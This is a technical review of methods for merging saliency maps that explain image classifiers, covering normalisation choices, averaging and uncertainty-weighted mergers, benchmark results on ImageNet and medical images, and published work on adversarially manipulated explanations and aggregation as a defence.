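A method that ignores the model's parameters, such as guided backpropagation, adds information about the image rather than the model to the merged map. Guided backpropagation fails the parameter randomisation test. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, fails it too. Maps from both methods looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

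In another test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about what the images show. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the handwritten digits.

The ophthalmology study suggested that such outlines can match human annotations well, so adding them may raise a merger's localisation score while making the merged map less informative about the model.

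*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that some of these failures may be artefacts of the tasks Adebayo and colleagues used. A team can run the randomisation test on its own network and images instead of relying on either paper. This takes one extra map per method and image, which requires a single pass for guided backpropagation and 4,000 passes for RISE.

### Larger models and weaker members

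Merging maps across models also requires choosing the models. In a thesis, Zafeiriou considered it plausible that models with better predictions also give more accurate explanations, and people often assume the same of larger models. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested the assumption about size on 11 networks with 6.9 million to 302.8 million parameters. They trained four ResNets and three DenseNets from scratch and fine-tuned four pretrained networks: a ResNet, a DenseNet and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

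The networks classified chest X-rays for Covid-19, chest X-rays for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and photographs of cats and dogs. Cedro and Chlebus trained each network three times. After each training run, they explained 200 test images with five methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP (which approximates Shapley values with gradients) and feature permutation (which swaps patches between images).

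The maps were compared with human annotations using two metrics. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of a map's K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the annotated region, where K is the number of pixels in that region. Dual-polarity precision averages the share of positive attribution inside the region and the share of negative attribution outside it.

Three model families, three datasets, five methods and two measures gave 90 tests of size:

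| Result | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model scored highest | 11 | 12% |
| Smaller models matched or beat the largest | 31 | 34% |
| No significant difference | 48 | 53% |

Most of the statistically significant differences were negligible to small. Pretraining did not help consistently either. Of 60 tests, 15 favoured the pretrained network, 15 favoured the one trained from scratch or showed a tie, and 30 found no significant difference. One pretrained network failed to converge on two of the three datasets, so part of that comparison is uninformative.

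The maps were poor enough that there may have been little difference to detect. A random ranking's rank accuracy would on average equal the annotated region's share of the image. That share is 0.181 for the Covid-19 images, where the maps scored 0.195 to 0.377; 0.297 for the pets, where they scored 0.293 to 0.458; and 0.014 for pneumothorax, where they scored 0.009 to 0.033. On the other measure, random signed maps score 0.5, and the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP all scored very close to that.

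The study is also a more direct test of size than of accuracy, because the small networks often predicted as well as the large ones. One pair of ResNet-50 networks had the same size but different accuracy. On pneumothorax, the pretrained network had an AUC of 0.87 and the one trained from scratch had 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With Integrated Gradients, the less accurate network had slightly higher rank accuracy, 0.020 against 0.018. Both values are close to chance, so this pair is only weak evidence against the assumption.

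A team that can run RISE on only one model therefore has no good reason to pick the largest. The largest transformer took 4.59 seconds to classify the Covid-19 test images and ResNet-18 took 1.22, so one pass can take almost four times as long on one model as on another. But a merged map meant to explain an ensemble's prediction still has to represent the models that made it, whatever their size.

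Members can also differ in quality when there is only one model. In *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, Mahlau and Nolde (2022) ranked seven methods on a ResNet-18 and averaged their maps, adding one method at a time from best to worst. The insertion score fell when they added the fourth, fifth and seventh methods. The deletion score was best with only two methods. Mahlau and Nolde recommend using every available map because the losses were small and searching for the best subset is tedious.

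That advice leaves out computation. RISE alone took 5,000 passes per image in those experiments. A team needs to search for a good subset only once per model, and if it drops a method, it saves that method's passes on every later image.

### Bringing maps to one resolution

For a 224 × 224 image, Grad-CAM on a ResNet typically produces a 7 × 7 grid, while a gradient map has a value for every pixel. Enlarging the grid turns each cell into a block of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, usually with smooth transitions between blocks, but it adds no detail. The alternative is to average the fine map within each cell or superpixel, which discards detail too fine to check against the coarse map.

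The choice between segments and pixels depends on how the team will use the merged map. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) tested 13 methods on networks that detect damaged barley grains. LIME and SHAP, which score whole segments, did best when the deletion test removed whole segments. Methods that score pixels did better when the test removed pixels, because a segment method gives every pixel in a segment the same score and the test must then order those pixels at random. A team can therefore use segments if it will read the merged map at the level of lesions or objects, but it needs pixels to examine fine structures.

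The team should decide what to do with signs before it changes the resolution, because positive and negative scores cancel when averaged. If a cell contains pixels scored +4, −4, +1 and −1, its average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 2.5.

Colour images raise the same problem, because many methods give each pixel a separate score for red, green and blue. If the scores are +0.6, −0.5 and −0.4, their mean is −0.1, weak evidence against the class, while their maximum is +0.6, strong evidence for it. Their root mean square is about 0.51, which doesn't show whether the evidence is for or against the class. Tětková and colleagues found that no such rule was clearly best in their tests, although the root mean square agreed best overall with annotations on one of their two measures.

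Rescaling has to come after resizing. If a team divides the 7 × 7 map by its sum before enlarging it, the total grows by a factor of about 1,024 and the map will dominate the merged result.

### Negative values

Negative values mean different things in different maps. In an occlusion map, a negative score means that covering the region raised the class score, so the region counted against the class. In a plain gradient map, it means that making the pixel brighter would lower the score, which doesn't directly show whether the pixel counted for or against the class. Averaging the two maps with their signs can therefore cancel values that don't conflict, so it is usually safer to take the absolute value of plain gradients.

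Grad-CAM maps have no negative values because ReLU removes them. If occlusion gives a region −0.4 and Grad-CAM gives it 0, the average of −0.2 suggests partial agreement, even though Grad-CAM cannot show evidence against the class. A team that wants a map of only the evidence for a class can also set the negative values of occlusion and Integrated Gradients to zero. If it wants to see every region that mattered, it can take absolute values, though the Grad-CAM map will still omit the opposing evidence.

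*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on convolutional networks and vision transformers, takes absolute values of all maps and then scales them to the range from 0 to 1. Signed and unsigned maps can then be compared by where they place their scores, but the signed maps no longer show whether a score is evidence for or against a class. Ancona and colleagues left absolute gradient maps out of their comparison for this reason.

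The signs can also contain most of a map's information about training. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network from the top down, the absolute values of its Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps kept much of their original ranking. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. With signs kept, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the size of the scores, while the signs depend on the weights. Both pass the randomisation test when signs are kept, but merging their absolute values may bring back much of the problem that ruled out guided backpropagation.

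### Normalisation

In the four-region example, the occlusion scores go up to 5, the CAM scores to 0.9 and the gradient scores only to 0.008. Without rescaling, the averages for A to D are about 1.64, 1.87, 0.10 and 0.40, so the merged order is B, A, D, C. The occlusion map alone gives the same order, so adding the CAM and gradient maps doesn't change it.

Dividing each map by its sum gives every member the same total:

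| Region | Gradient | Occlusion | CAM | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

By mean score, the regions now rank A, B, C, D. Region A is first because all three methods score it highly, and B falls to second because only occlusion ranks it first.

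Other common formulas for normalising a map φ are:

- min–max scaling: φ′ = (φ − min φ) / (max φ − min φ)
- division by the root of the summed squares: φ′ = φ / √(Σ φᵢ²)
- standardisation: φ′ = (φ − mean φ) / (standard deviation of φ)

They all give the order A, B, C, D in this example, but they can disagree when the member maps distribute their scores differently. Suppose one map of 100 regions gives a single region a score of 1 and the rest 0, while another gives 50 different regions a score of 1 and the rest 0. After min–max scaling, the average is 0.5 for all 51 regions. After division by the sum, the first map's region averages 0.5 and each of the other 50 averages 0.01. Min–max scaling therefore favours broad maps, whereas division by the sum favours sparse ones.

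Mahlau and Nolde saw this effect on real images. Without normalisation, PolyCAM, a finer-grained CAM variant with large raw values, dominated the average of their seven maps. With min–max scaling, broad maps such as those of Grad-CAM and RISE contributed more than the others. When they tested the average map on 2,000 images, min–max scaling gave the best insertion score, while dividing by either the sum of absolute values or the root of the summed squares gave the best deletion score. Standardisation was close behind on both scores, so they recommend it as the best compromise. Some later work assumes the maps already share a scale. For example, *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) starts from maps that run from 0 to 1.

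Min–max scaling is also fragile because it depends only on the lowest and highest pixels. If one noisy pixel scores 100 and all the others lie between 0 and 5, scaling squeezes the others between 0 and 0.05. Tětková and colleagues reduce this effect in their displays by dividing by the 99th percentile instead of the maximum.

They also compute that percentile over a whole set of images. Scaling each image separately makes the strongest region of every map equally bright, even when the model found hardly any evidence in an image. Using the same constant for all of a method's maps keeps the weak ones faint. This requires a reference set of images, but the team can then process new images without recomputing the constant.

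For the merger itself, Tětková and colleagues go further and give every map the same distribution. They sort a map's pixels by score and replace the scores, in the same order, with values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This removes outliers and differences in the shape of the distributions, but it also loses the original distances between scores. If two pixels hold nearly all the attribution and the rest is noise, the transformation spreads the noise over the same range as real evidence in another map.

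### Mean, maximum and minimum

The last three columns of the table show three ways of merging the same normalised maps. The maximum keeps each region's highest score and ranks the regions B, A, C, D, because occlusion gives B 0.50. The minimum keeps the lowest score and ranks them A, B, D, C, because occlusion gives C zero. The maximum therefore suits a user who would rather inspect a false lead than miss a region. The minimum shows only evidence that appears in every map, so one insensitive method can remove real evidence from the result.

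Mahlau and Nolde tested a range of percentiles, from 0 (the minimum) through 50 (the median) to 100 (the maximum). The insertion score was best at the 40th percentile and the deletion score at the 10th. No percentile gave a better insertion score than taking the mean.

*NormEnsembleXAI* (Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek, 2024) compared normalisation and merging functions together. It used twelve methods to explain a ResNet-18 on 500 images, ten from each of 50 classes: the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, guided backpropagation, deconvolution (closely related to guided backpropagation), Noise Tunnel (which adds noise to the input, as SmoothGrad does), LIME, KernelSHAP, Shapley value sampling, occlusion and feature ablation. By the criteria above, several of these methods are closely related, and guided backpropagation would not have qualified.

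They computed the statistics for each method over all images and pixels, and tried three normalisations:

- standardisation: φ′ = (φ − mean) / (standard deviation)
- robust standardisation: φ′ = (φ − median) / (interquartile range)
- second-moment scaling: φ′ = φ / (standard deviation, averaged over the colour channels)

The first two centre the map by subtracting its mean or median, and Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues warn that this can flip signs. In the four-region example, the occlusion map has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.06. Region D, whose removal lowered the class score by 1, becomes (1 − 2.5) / 2.06 ≈ −0.73 and now looks like evidence against the class. The order within the map stays the same, so averaging still works for ranking regions. Taking absolute values after centring can distort the ranking, because region C, which had no effect, becomes −1.21 and its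 absolute value ties with that of B, the most important region. Second-moment scaling avoids both problems because it divides the values without centring them.

The researchers combined each normalisation with four merging functions: the maximum, minimum, mean and "max_abs", presumably the largest absolute value. They scored the results on five measures. Pixel flipping and sparseness are as described earlier, and localisation is measured with the pointing game. The randomisation score compares the map for the predicted class with one for a different class, and a high value means the map hardly depends on the class. The robustness score measures how fast the map changes when the input changes slightly. Arrows show whether higher or lower scores are better.

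| Normalisation | Merging function | Pixel flipping ↓ | Localisation ↑ | Sparseness ↑ | Randomisation ↓ | Robustness ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | Maximum | 0.022 | 0.670 | 0.359 | 0.590 | 0.207 |
| | Minimum | 0.058 | 0.638 | 0.304 | 0.631 | 0.184 |
| | Mean | 0.023 | 0.790 | 0.462 | 0.107 | 0.325 |
| | max_abs | 0.024 | 0.700 | 0.275 | 0.682 | 0.196 |
| Robust standardisation | Maximum | 0.064 | 0.750 | 0.778 | 0.480 | 0.862 |
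| | Minimum | 0.072 | 0.635 | 0.823 | 0.503 | 0.816 |
| | Mean | 0.061 | 0.700 | 0.728 | 0.344 | 1.064 |
| | max_abs | 0.066 | 0.710 | 0.692 | 0.374 | 0.956 |
| Second-moment scaling | Maximum | 0.022 | 0.660 | 0.311 | 0.582 | 0.218 |
| | Minimum | 0.078 | 0.570 | 0.364 | 0.599 | 0.189 |
| | Mean | 0.023 | 0.790 | 0.469 | 0.167 | 0.314 |
| | max_abs | 0.023 | 0.680 | 0.276 | 0.658 | 0.201 |

With standardisation, switching from the mean to the maximum barely affects pixel flipping but raises the randomisation score from 0.107 to 0.590. This is probably because the maximum keeps whatever any member highlights, including the outlines that guided backpropagation produces for every class, while the mean dilutes those outlines.

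Robust standardisation gives the sparsest and least stable maps. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues attribute the instability to the median and interquartile range, which do not vary smoothly. Another possible cause is that a sparse map, with most of its scores near zero, has a tiny interquartile range. Dividing by that range inflates the map's scores until they dominate the merged map, which would also explain the high sparseness.

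They then compared their two best combinations with the average score of the twelve members and with two more elaborate mergers, Autoweighted, which sets weights from quality scores, and SupervisedXAI, which learns from human annotations:

| Map | Pixel flipping ↓ | Localisation ↑ | Sparseness ↑ | Randomisation ↓ | Robustness ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 0.051 | 0.720 | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.549 |
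| Autoweighted | 0.024 | 0.760 | 0.526 | 0.344 | 0.249 |
| SupervisedXAI, no image weights | 0.104 | 0.760 | 0.393 | 0.757 | 0.217 |
| SupervisedXAI, automatic image weights | 0.102 | 0.810 | 0.395 | 0.735 | 0.227 |
| Standardisation and mean | 0.023 | 0.790 | 0.462 | 0.107 | 0.325 |
| Second-moment scaling and mean | 0.023 | 0.790 | 0.469 | 0.167 | 0.314 |

Standardising and averaging the maps cut the pixel-flipping score from 0.051 to 0.023 and raised localisation from 0.720 to 0.790. Sparseness fell from 0.553 to 0.462, as expected when twelve maps highlight partly different places. The gain depends on the settings, since all four robust mergers and all three minimum mergers did worse on pixel flipping than the average member.

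The average member's score is what a user could expect from picking one of the twelve methods at random, and it is much easier to beat than the best member's. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues say that on every measure at least one single method beat the merged maps, though not the same one each time. Merging therefore makes sense here for a user who doesn't know which method to trust, because one merged map did reasonably well on most measures. The experiment covers only one network and a small set of images, so the exact ranking of the settings may not hold for other networks or images.

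Merging the maps on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor took 0.114 seconds with standardising and averaging and 0.088 seconds with second-moment scaling, compared with 48.7 seconds for Autoweighted and 41.9 seconds for SupervisedXAI trained on 500 images. These times do not include making the twelve member maps.

Tětková and colleagues ranked a merged map, the mean of 13 methods' maps, against each of its members. Across all their measures, it came ninth of 14 for one type of grain damage and seventh for the other. They suspect that missing results, which they filled in with medians, lowered its rank, and it beat every member on some individual measures. But one version of LRP came first for both types of damage and needs only a single backward pass, whereas the merged map requires running all 13 methods, including LIME with 1,000 samples.

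## Averaging maps and discounting disagreement

In the barley study, the plain average of 13 maps ranked below several of those maps. This result is consistent with the usual mathematical argument for averaging, which comes from *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019; revised 2020). Rieger and Hansen describe their paper as the first to explore merged explanations of individual image classifications. They took the idea from model ensembles, where averaging predictions often reduces error.

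### The error of an average map

Suppose that a prediction has a true attribution map T. Let E₁ to E_J be J member maps on a common scale, and let Ē be their average. The error of a map is the sum, over all pixels, of its squared differences from T. For each member,

Eⱼ − T = (Eⱼ − Ē) + (Ē − T)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members produces two squared terms and a cross term, 2(Ē − T) · (1/J) Σⱼ (Eⱼ − Ē). The cross term is zero because the members' deviations from their own average add up to zero. This leaves

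(1/J) Σⱼ ‖Eⱼ − T‖² = ‖Ē − T‖² + (1/J) Σⱼ ‖Eⱼ − Ē‖²

The left side is the members' mean error. The right side is the error of the average map plus the spread of the members around it. Since the spread can't be negative, the average map's error is never larger than the members' mean error, and it is smaller unless all the members are identical.

Region B of the four-region example shows the extent of this guarantee. After normalisation, its scores in the gradient, occlusion and CAM maps are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, so the average is 0.33. The table shows the squared errors for three possible true scores.

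| True score of B | Gradient | Occlusion | CAM | Mean of members | Average map | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 0.50 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.016 |
| 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.071 | 0.016 |

If the true score is 0.40, some members are too high and others too low, and the average is more accurate than any of the three. If it is 0.50, occlusion is exactly right, and the average is less accurate than occlusion alone. If it is 0.60, every member is too low, so the average is too low as well.

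The spread is the same in each row because it depends only on the members. Without knowing the truth, a team can therefore calculate how much the average improves on a typical member, but not the error that remains. A large improvement also doesn't by itself show that the average is accurate. Suppose the true score is 0.40 and the team adds a fourth map that gives B a score of 1. The spread grows from 0.016 to 0.095, yet the error of the average map more than doubles, from 0.004 to 0.010. The improvement over a typical member is larger mainly because the typical member's error has grown so much.

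How much error remains depends on how far the members share their mistakes. If every member has an expected error of v and the errors of any two members correlate at ρ, the expected error of the average is

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

With five members and unrelated errors, the variance of the average is a fifth of v. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 60% of v, and adding more members cannot bring it below half of v. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, found a similar limit for scores that measure a feature's importance across a whole dataset. Averaging the scores of several models reduces their variance but not the bias caused by the models' own prediction errors.

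Paillard and colleagues can define the true score as the score of the best possible predictor. No such definition covers a slope, a removal effect and a layer activation at once, so Rieger and Hansen assume that a true map, T, exists. Their derivation would work equally well with any other map in place of T. The average has a lower squared error than the typical member whether T is a doctor's annotation, the output of an edge detector or random noise. The decomposition therefore doesn't show whether the members approximate anything worth knowing.

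### AGG-Mean and AGG-Var

Rieger and Hansen proposed two ways of merging maps. AGG-Mean scales each map so that its scores add up to 1 and then takes the average, which treats all the methods as equally good. AGG-Var also reduces the score of pixels on which the members disagree:

AGG-Var = Ē / (s + ε)

Here s is the standard deviation of the members' scores at that pixel, and ε is a constant that keeps the divisor away from zero. Despite its name, AGG-Var divides by the standard deviation and not by the variance. The normalised example gives the following results:

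| Region | Mean (AGG-Mean) | Standard deviation | AGG-Var, ε = 0.1 | AGG-Var, ε = 0.677 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.024 | 3.37 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.125 | 1.48 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.122 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

With ε = 0.1, region D ranks above C despite its lower mean score. All three methods give D exactly 0.10, so they agree that it is weak, and the division raises its rank because they agree. Without ε, D's score would be infinite.

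Region B falls from 80% of A's score to 44%. The formula treats the disagreement about B as uncertainty, but if the methods disagree because of saturation, AGG-Var discounts real evidence. It can also make shared errors look reliable, because near-identical members have a small standard deviation.

Rieger and Hansen set ε to ten times the mean standard deviation over the whole dataset, after also trying factors of 1 and 100. In the example, the mean standard deviation is 0.0677, so their rule gives an ε of 0.677 and restores the order A, B, C, D. But a constant this large leaves disagreement with little effect. The divisor ranges only from 0.677 for D to 0.802 for B, so B's score is about 16% lower than it would be if the members agreed perfectly. Any constant above about 0.245 would keep C ahead of D.

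### The ImageNet test

Rieger and Hansen tested both mergers on five networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a variant of the deletion test called iterative removal of features (IROF), which they describe in *IROF* (2020). An algorithm divides the image into about 300 segments of similar colour. The test ranks the segments by their mean attribution, replaces them one by one with the dataset's average colour, and records the class score as a share of its original value. The IROF score is the area above the resulting curve, so higher is better. The scores below come from 100 correctly classified images.

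| Map | ResNet101 | Xception | Inception | VGG19 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 61.0 | 50.1 | 60.3 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| Edge detector | 74.5 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 79.6 | 75.6 |
| LIME | 67.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.4 | 66.7 |
| Plain gradient | 75.6 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 81.4 | 76.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 77.6 | 74.8 | 73.7 | 84.3 | 80.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 76.0 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 79.8 | 76.2 |
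| SmoothGrad | 77.7 | 75.0 | 77.9 | 83.9 | 77.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.8 | 73.5 | 78.7 | 86.1 | 78.5 |
| AGG-Mean | 81.1 | 76.7 | 79.9 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| AGG-Var | 81.2 | 76.7 | 80.4 | 86.7 | 81.0 |

On ResNet101, AGG-Mean scored 81.1, while the best single method, Grad-CAM, scored 77.8. An edge detector, which uses no information from the network, scored 74.5, so merging doubled the lead over it from 3.3 to 6.6 points. This is a better result than the decomposition guarantees, because the average beat the best method and not just the typical one.

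The gains were smaller on Xception (1.7 points), Inception (1.2) and VGG19 (0.5). On ResNet50, AGG-Mean tied with guided backpropagation at 80.9, although the paper claims that AGG-Mean beat every individual method on every network.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The paper reports that all standard errors are below 0.05, probably on a scale from 0 to 1, which would allow standard errors of up to 5 points in the table. If 0.05 were in the table's units, the standard deviation across 100 images would have to be under half a point, which is implausible. Comparisons between methods are more precise than that because every method was tested on the same images, but a lead of 0.5 points is still weak evidence.

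AGG-Var beat AGG-Mean by at most 0.5 points, as expected with such a large constant. The two also scored almost the same in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, where fitted weights did better than both.

LIME is in the table only for comparison. The merged maps combine the other five methods, which all rely on gradients, so the experiment doesn't test whether merging gradient-based with perturbation-based maps helps. LIME did worse than the edge detector on three of the five networks. Rieger and Hansen attribute its erratic scores to random sampling.

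The edge detector's high scores are a reason to be cautious about the measure. In a second test in *IROF*, on a network that classifies skin diseases, the edge detector scored 30.3, above Integrated Gradients (29.2) and the plain gradient (25.7). Removing segments with strong edges seems to damage a prediction whatever the network has learned. Guided backpropagation, which behaves much like an edge detector, is one of the five merged methods, so some of the merged map's advantage may come from the structure of the image.

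Merging helped less on small greyscale images. For these, Rieger and Hansen removed random sets of 10 to 780 pixels and correlated the fall in the model's output with the sum of the removed pixels' scores. On pictures of clothing, the merged maps did best, but on handwritten digits guided backpropagation did about as well as AGG-Mean. The researchers suspect that explanations of simple tasks are less uncertain, which leaves less to average out.

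They also compared the maps with human judgement, using 90 ImageNet images on which ten people had marked the segments they considered important. The score is the cosine similarity between map and annotation, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Map | VGG19 | ResNet50 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| AGG-Mean | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| AGG-Var | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
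| Average of SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The remaining three members scored between 0.42 and 0.49. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* states in its text that the merged maps did not surpass the best single method, but in its table AGG-Var surpasses that method on all three networks. The standard errors, again below 0.05, may be as large as these differences.

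Averaging only SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM beat AGG-Mean on every network, so including the three weaker methods probably made the average worse. The pair would also take about half the computation. With 50 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and 50 steps for Integrated Gradients, it needs 51 passes, while all five methods need 103. However, Rieger and Hansen picked the pair because it had scored best on these same images, so its lead is probably somewhat inflated.

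### Scoring pixels as in Bayesian optimisation

To make better use of the disagreement between maps, Mahlau and Nolde borrowed a method from Bayesian optimisation, a technique for finding good settings when each trial is expensive. An engineer tuning a chemical process, for example, can't try every temperature. Bayesian optimisation predicts the yield at each temperature, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and combines the two in an acquisition function that picks the next temperature to try.

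Mahlau and Nolde treat each pixel as a candidate. The mean m of the member maps at that pixel is the prediction, and their standard deviation s is the uncertainty. They compute the acquisition function once per pixel and use the result as the merged map. Their most successful choice was the upper confidence bound:

UCB = m + λ · s

An engineer would normally choose a positive λ, because an uncertain candidate might be excellent and so is worth trying. Mahlau and Nolde expected a negative λ to work better for maps, since an important pixel should score highly in all of them. They tested values from −2 to 2 and got the best insertion score at −0.6.

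The effect depends on how the maps are normalised. If the four-region maps each sum to 1, λ = −0.5 gives regions A to D scores of 0.40, 0.27, 0.09 and 0.10, and D overtakes C as it did with AGG-Var. If the maps are standardised, as in Mahlau and Nolde's main comparison, the scores are 1.02, 0.04, −0.85 and −1.18, and C stays ahead of D.

Two other acquisition functions compare each pixel with the highest mean anywhere in the map. Probability of improvement estimates how likely the pixel's score is to exceed that value by a set margin, and expected improvement estimates by how much. Mahlau and Nolde tested all the acquisition functions on a ResNet-18 with 2,000 images each from ImageNet and a collection of German traffic signs. They tuned the settings on ImageNet and reused them for the signs.

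| Merger | ImageNet insertion ↑ | ImageNet deletion ↓ | Signs insertion ↑ | Signs deletion ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.3808 | 0.0296 | 0.6740 | 0.0667 |
| AGG-Var with adjustable weight | 0.3819 | 0.0296 | 0.6739 | 0.0671 |
| Upper confidence bound, λ = −0.5 | 0.3896 | 0.0298 | 0.6798 | 0.0657 |
| Expected improvement | 0.3397 | 0.0298 | 0.6681 | 0.0673 |
| Probability of improvement | 0.3098 | 0.0304 | 0.6306 | 0.0817 |

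The upper confidence bound improved insertion on ImageNet by about 2% over the plain average, but its deletion score was very slightly worse. The traffic signs are the fairer test because Mahlau and Nolde did not tune the settings on them, and there the upper confidence bound was slightly better on both measures. Probability of improvement scored badly because it produces a nearly black-and-white map, while insertion and deletion depend on a fine ordering of the pixels.

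For AGG-Var, Mahlau and Nolde added a weight on the standard deviation. The best weight was 10⁻⁷, and the scores stayed close to those of the plain average. Standardisation may be part of the reason. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues warn that centring a map can make positive scores negative. Dividing a negative mean by a larger number moves it towards zero. Suppose two regions have a mean of −0.5 and ε is 0.1. If the members agree exactly on the first region and have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the second, the first gets −5 and the second gets about −0.83, so the second ranks higher because of the disagreement. The upper confidence bound doesn't have this problem, since subtracting a multiple of s always lowers the score.

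Whether merging beat the best member depends on the measure. On ImageNet, the plain average had a better insertion score than any of the seven members, but three of them had better deletion scores: Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients (which averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines) and iGOS++ (which searches for a mask that changes the prediction). The upper confidence bound did not close this gap. Because those three methods did much worse on insertion, it is more accurate to call the average the better compromise than to conclude, as Mahlau and Nolde do, that it is better than every individual map.

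Discounting disagreement also requires enough maps, since a standard deviation computed from two or three is a very rough estimate. With small sets of maps, the plain average had better deletion scores than the upper confidence bound, but as the sets grew, the upper confidence bound did better.

Unlike Rieger and Hansen, Mahlau and Nolde merged maps across families by including RISE. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients and Grad-CAM together needed about 890 passes, so the 5,000 passes for RISE made up most of the computation. Mahlau and Nolde did not report a score for the merged map with only RISE removed, so it is unclear whether RISE improved the map enough to justify the extra passes.

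### Deliberately manipulated explanations

Someone may want to falsify an attribution map, for example to hide that a company's hiring model uses a discriminatory feature, a practice known as fairwashing. An attacker can do this by altering an image so slightly that people don't notice and the prediction stays the same, but the map changes to whatever the attacker wants. Rieger and Hansen (2020) propose merging maps as protection in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, arguing that one small alteration is unlikely to work on several methods at once.

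The attack Rieger and Hansen used starts with a target map from a different image. It adjusts the original image's pixels step by step to bring its map closer to the target, while changing the image and the network's output as little as possible. For gradient-based methods, this requires second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. The attacker therefore replaces each ReLU with a smooth approximation during the attack. Rieger and Hansen switched back to the original network before computing the final maps.

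In one scenario the attacker doesn't know which method the defender will use. Rieger and Hansen aimed the attack at guided backpropagation and then explained the altered images with LRP. For most of 100 images, the LRP map moved much less towards the target than the guided backpropagation map did. A defender could exploit this without merging maps, by choosing a method at random and keeping the choice secret.

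In the harder scenario, the defender uses AGG-Mean on three maps: plain gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP. The merger leaves out Integrated Gradients because it takes about 30 times as much computation as the others. The attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, the three methods and their proportions. The attacker also has full control over the image but can't change the network. The table shows, for 100 images on a VGG16 network, how much closer the attack brought each map to its target. A score of 0 in the first two columns means the attack had no effect.

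| Map under attack | Rise in correlation with target | Rise in overlap of top 10% of pixels | Mean squared change to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| AGG-Mean | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

The attack changed the merged map least but still largely succeeded, raising the map's correlation with a false map by 0.54. The paper's claim that aggregation makes the network robust is therefore too strong. On a third measure, squared error, AGG-Mean was barely better than the plain gradient (−0.89 against −0.92, where 0 is ideal), though Rieger and Hansen found that this measure matched visible changes poorly.

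The attacks on AGG-Mean also changed the images least, about half as much as the attacks on the plain gradient and an eighth as much as those on guided backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen take this as further evidence of robustness, but it could equally mean that a stronger attack was possible. A fairer comparison would allow the same amount of change for every map and tune the attack separately for each.

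In another experiment, the attacker tried to remove all attribution from a square in the middle of the image. In the 2019 paper, AGG-Mean kept 31% of the square's original attribution, Integrated Gradients 21%, the plain gradient 20%, and guided backpropagation and LRP 2% each. In the 2020 paper, AGG-Mean kept 14% and the single methods between 1% and 6%. The set-ups evidently differed, since the square held about 10% of the total attribution in the first version and 37% in the second. AGG-Mean kept the most both times, but it still lost more than two-thirds of the square's attribution.

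Rieger and Hansen suggest that averaging different methods smooths the map, much as SmoothGrad does. If so, merging three single-pass methods gives some of SmoothGrad's protection with three passes instead of 50. They did not compare averaging with SmoothGrad under attack, and they left AGG-Var out of their attacks because its divisor makes the attacker's optimisation awkward. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024), a later paper on merged explanations, leaves testing its ensemble against attacks to future work.

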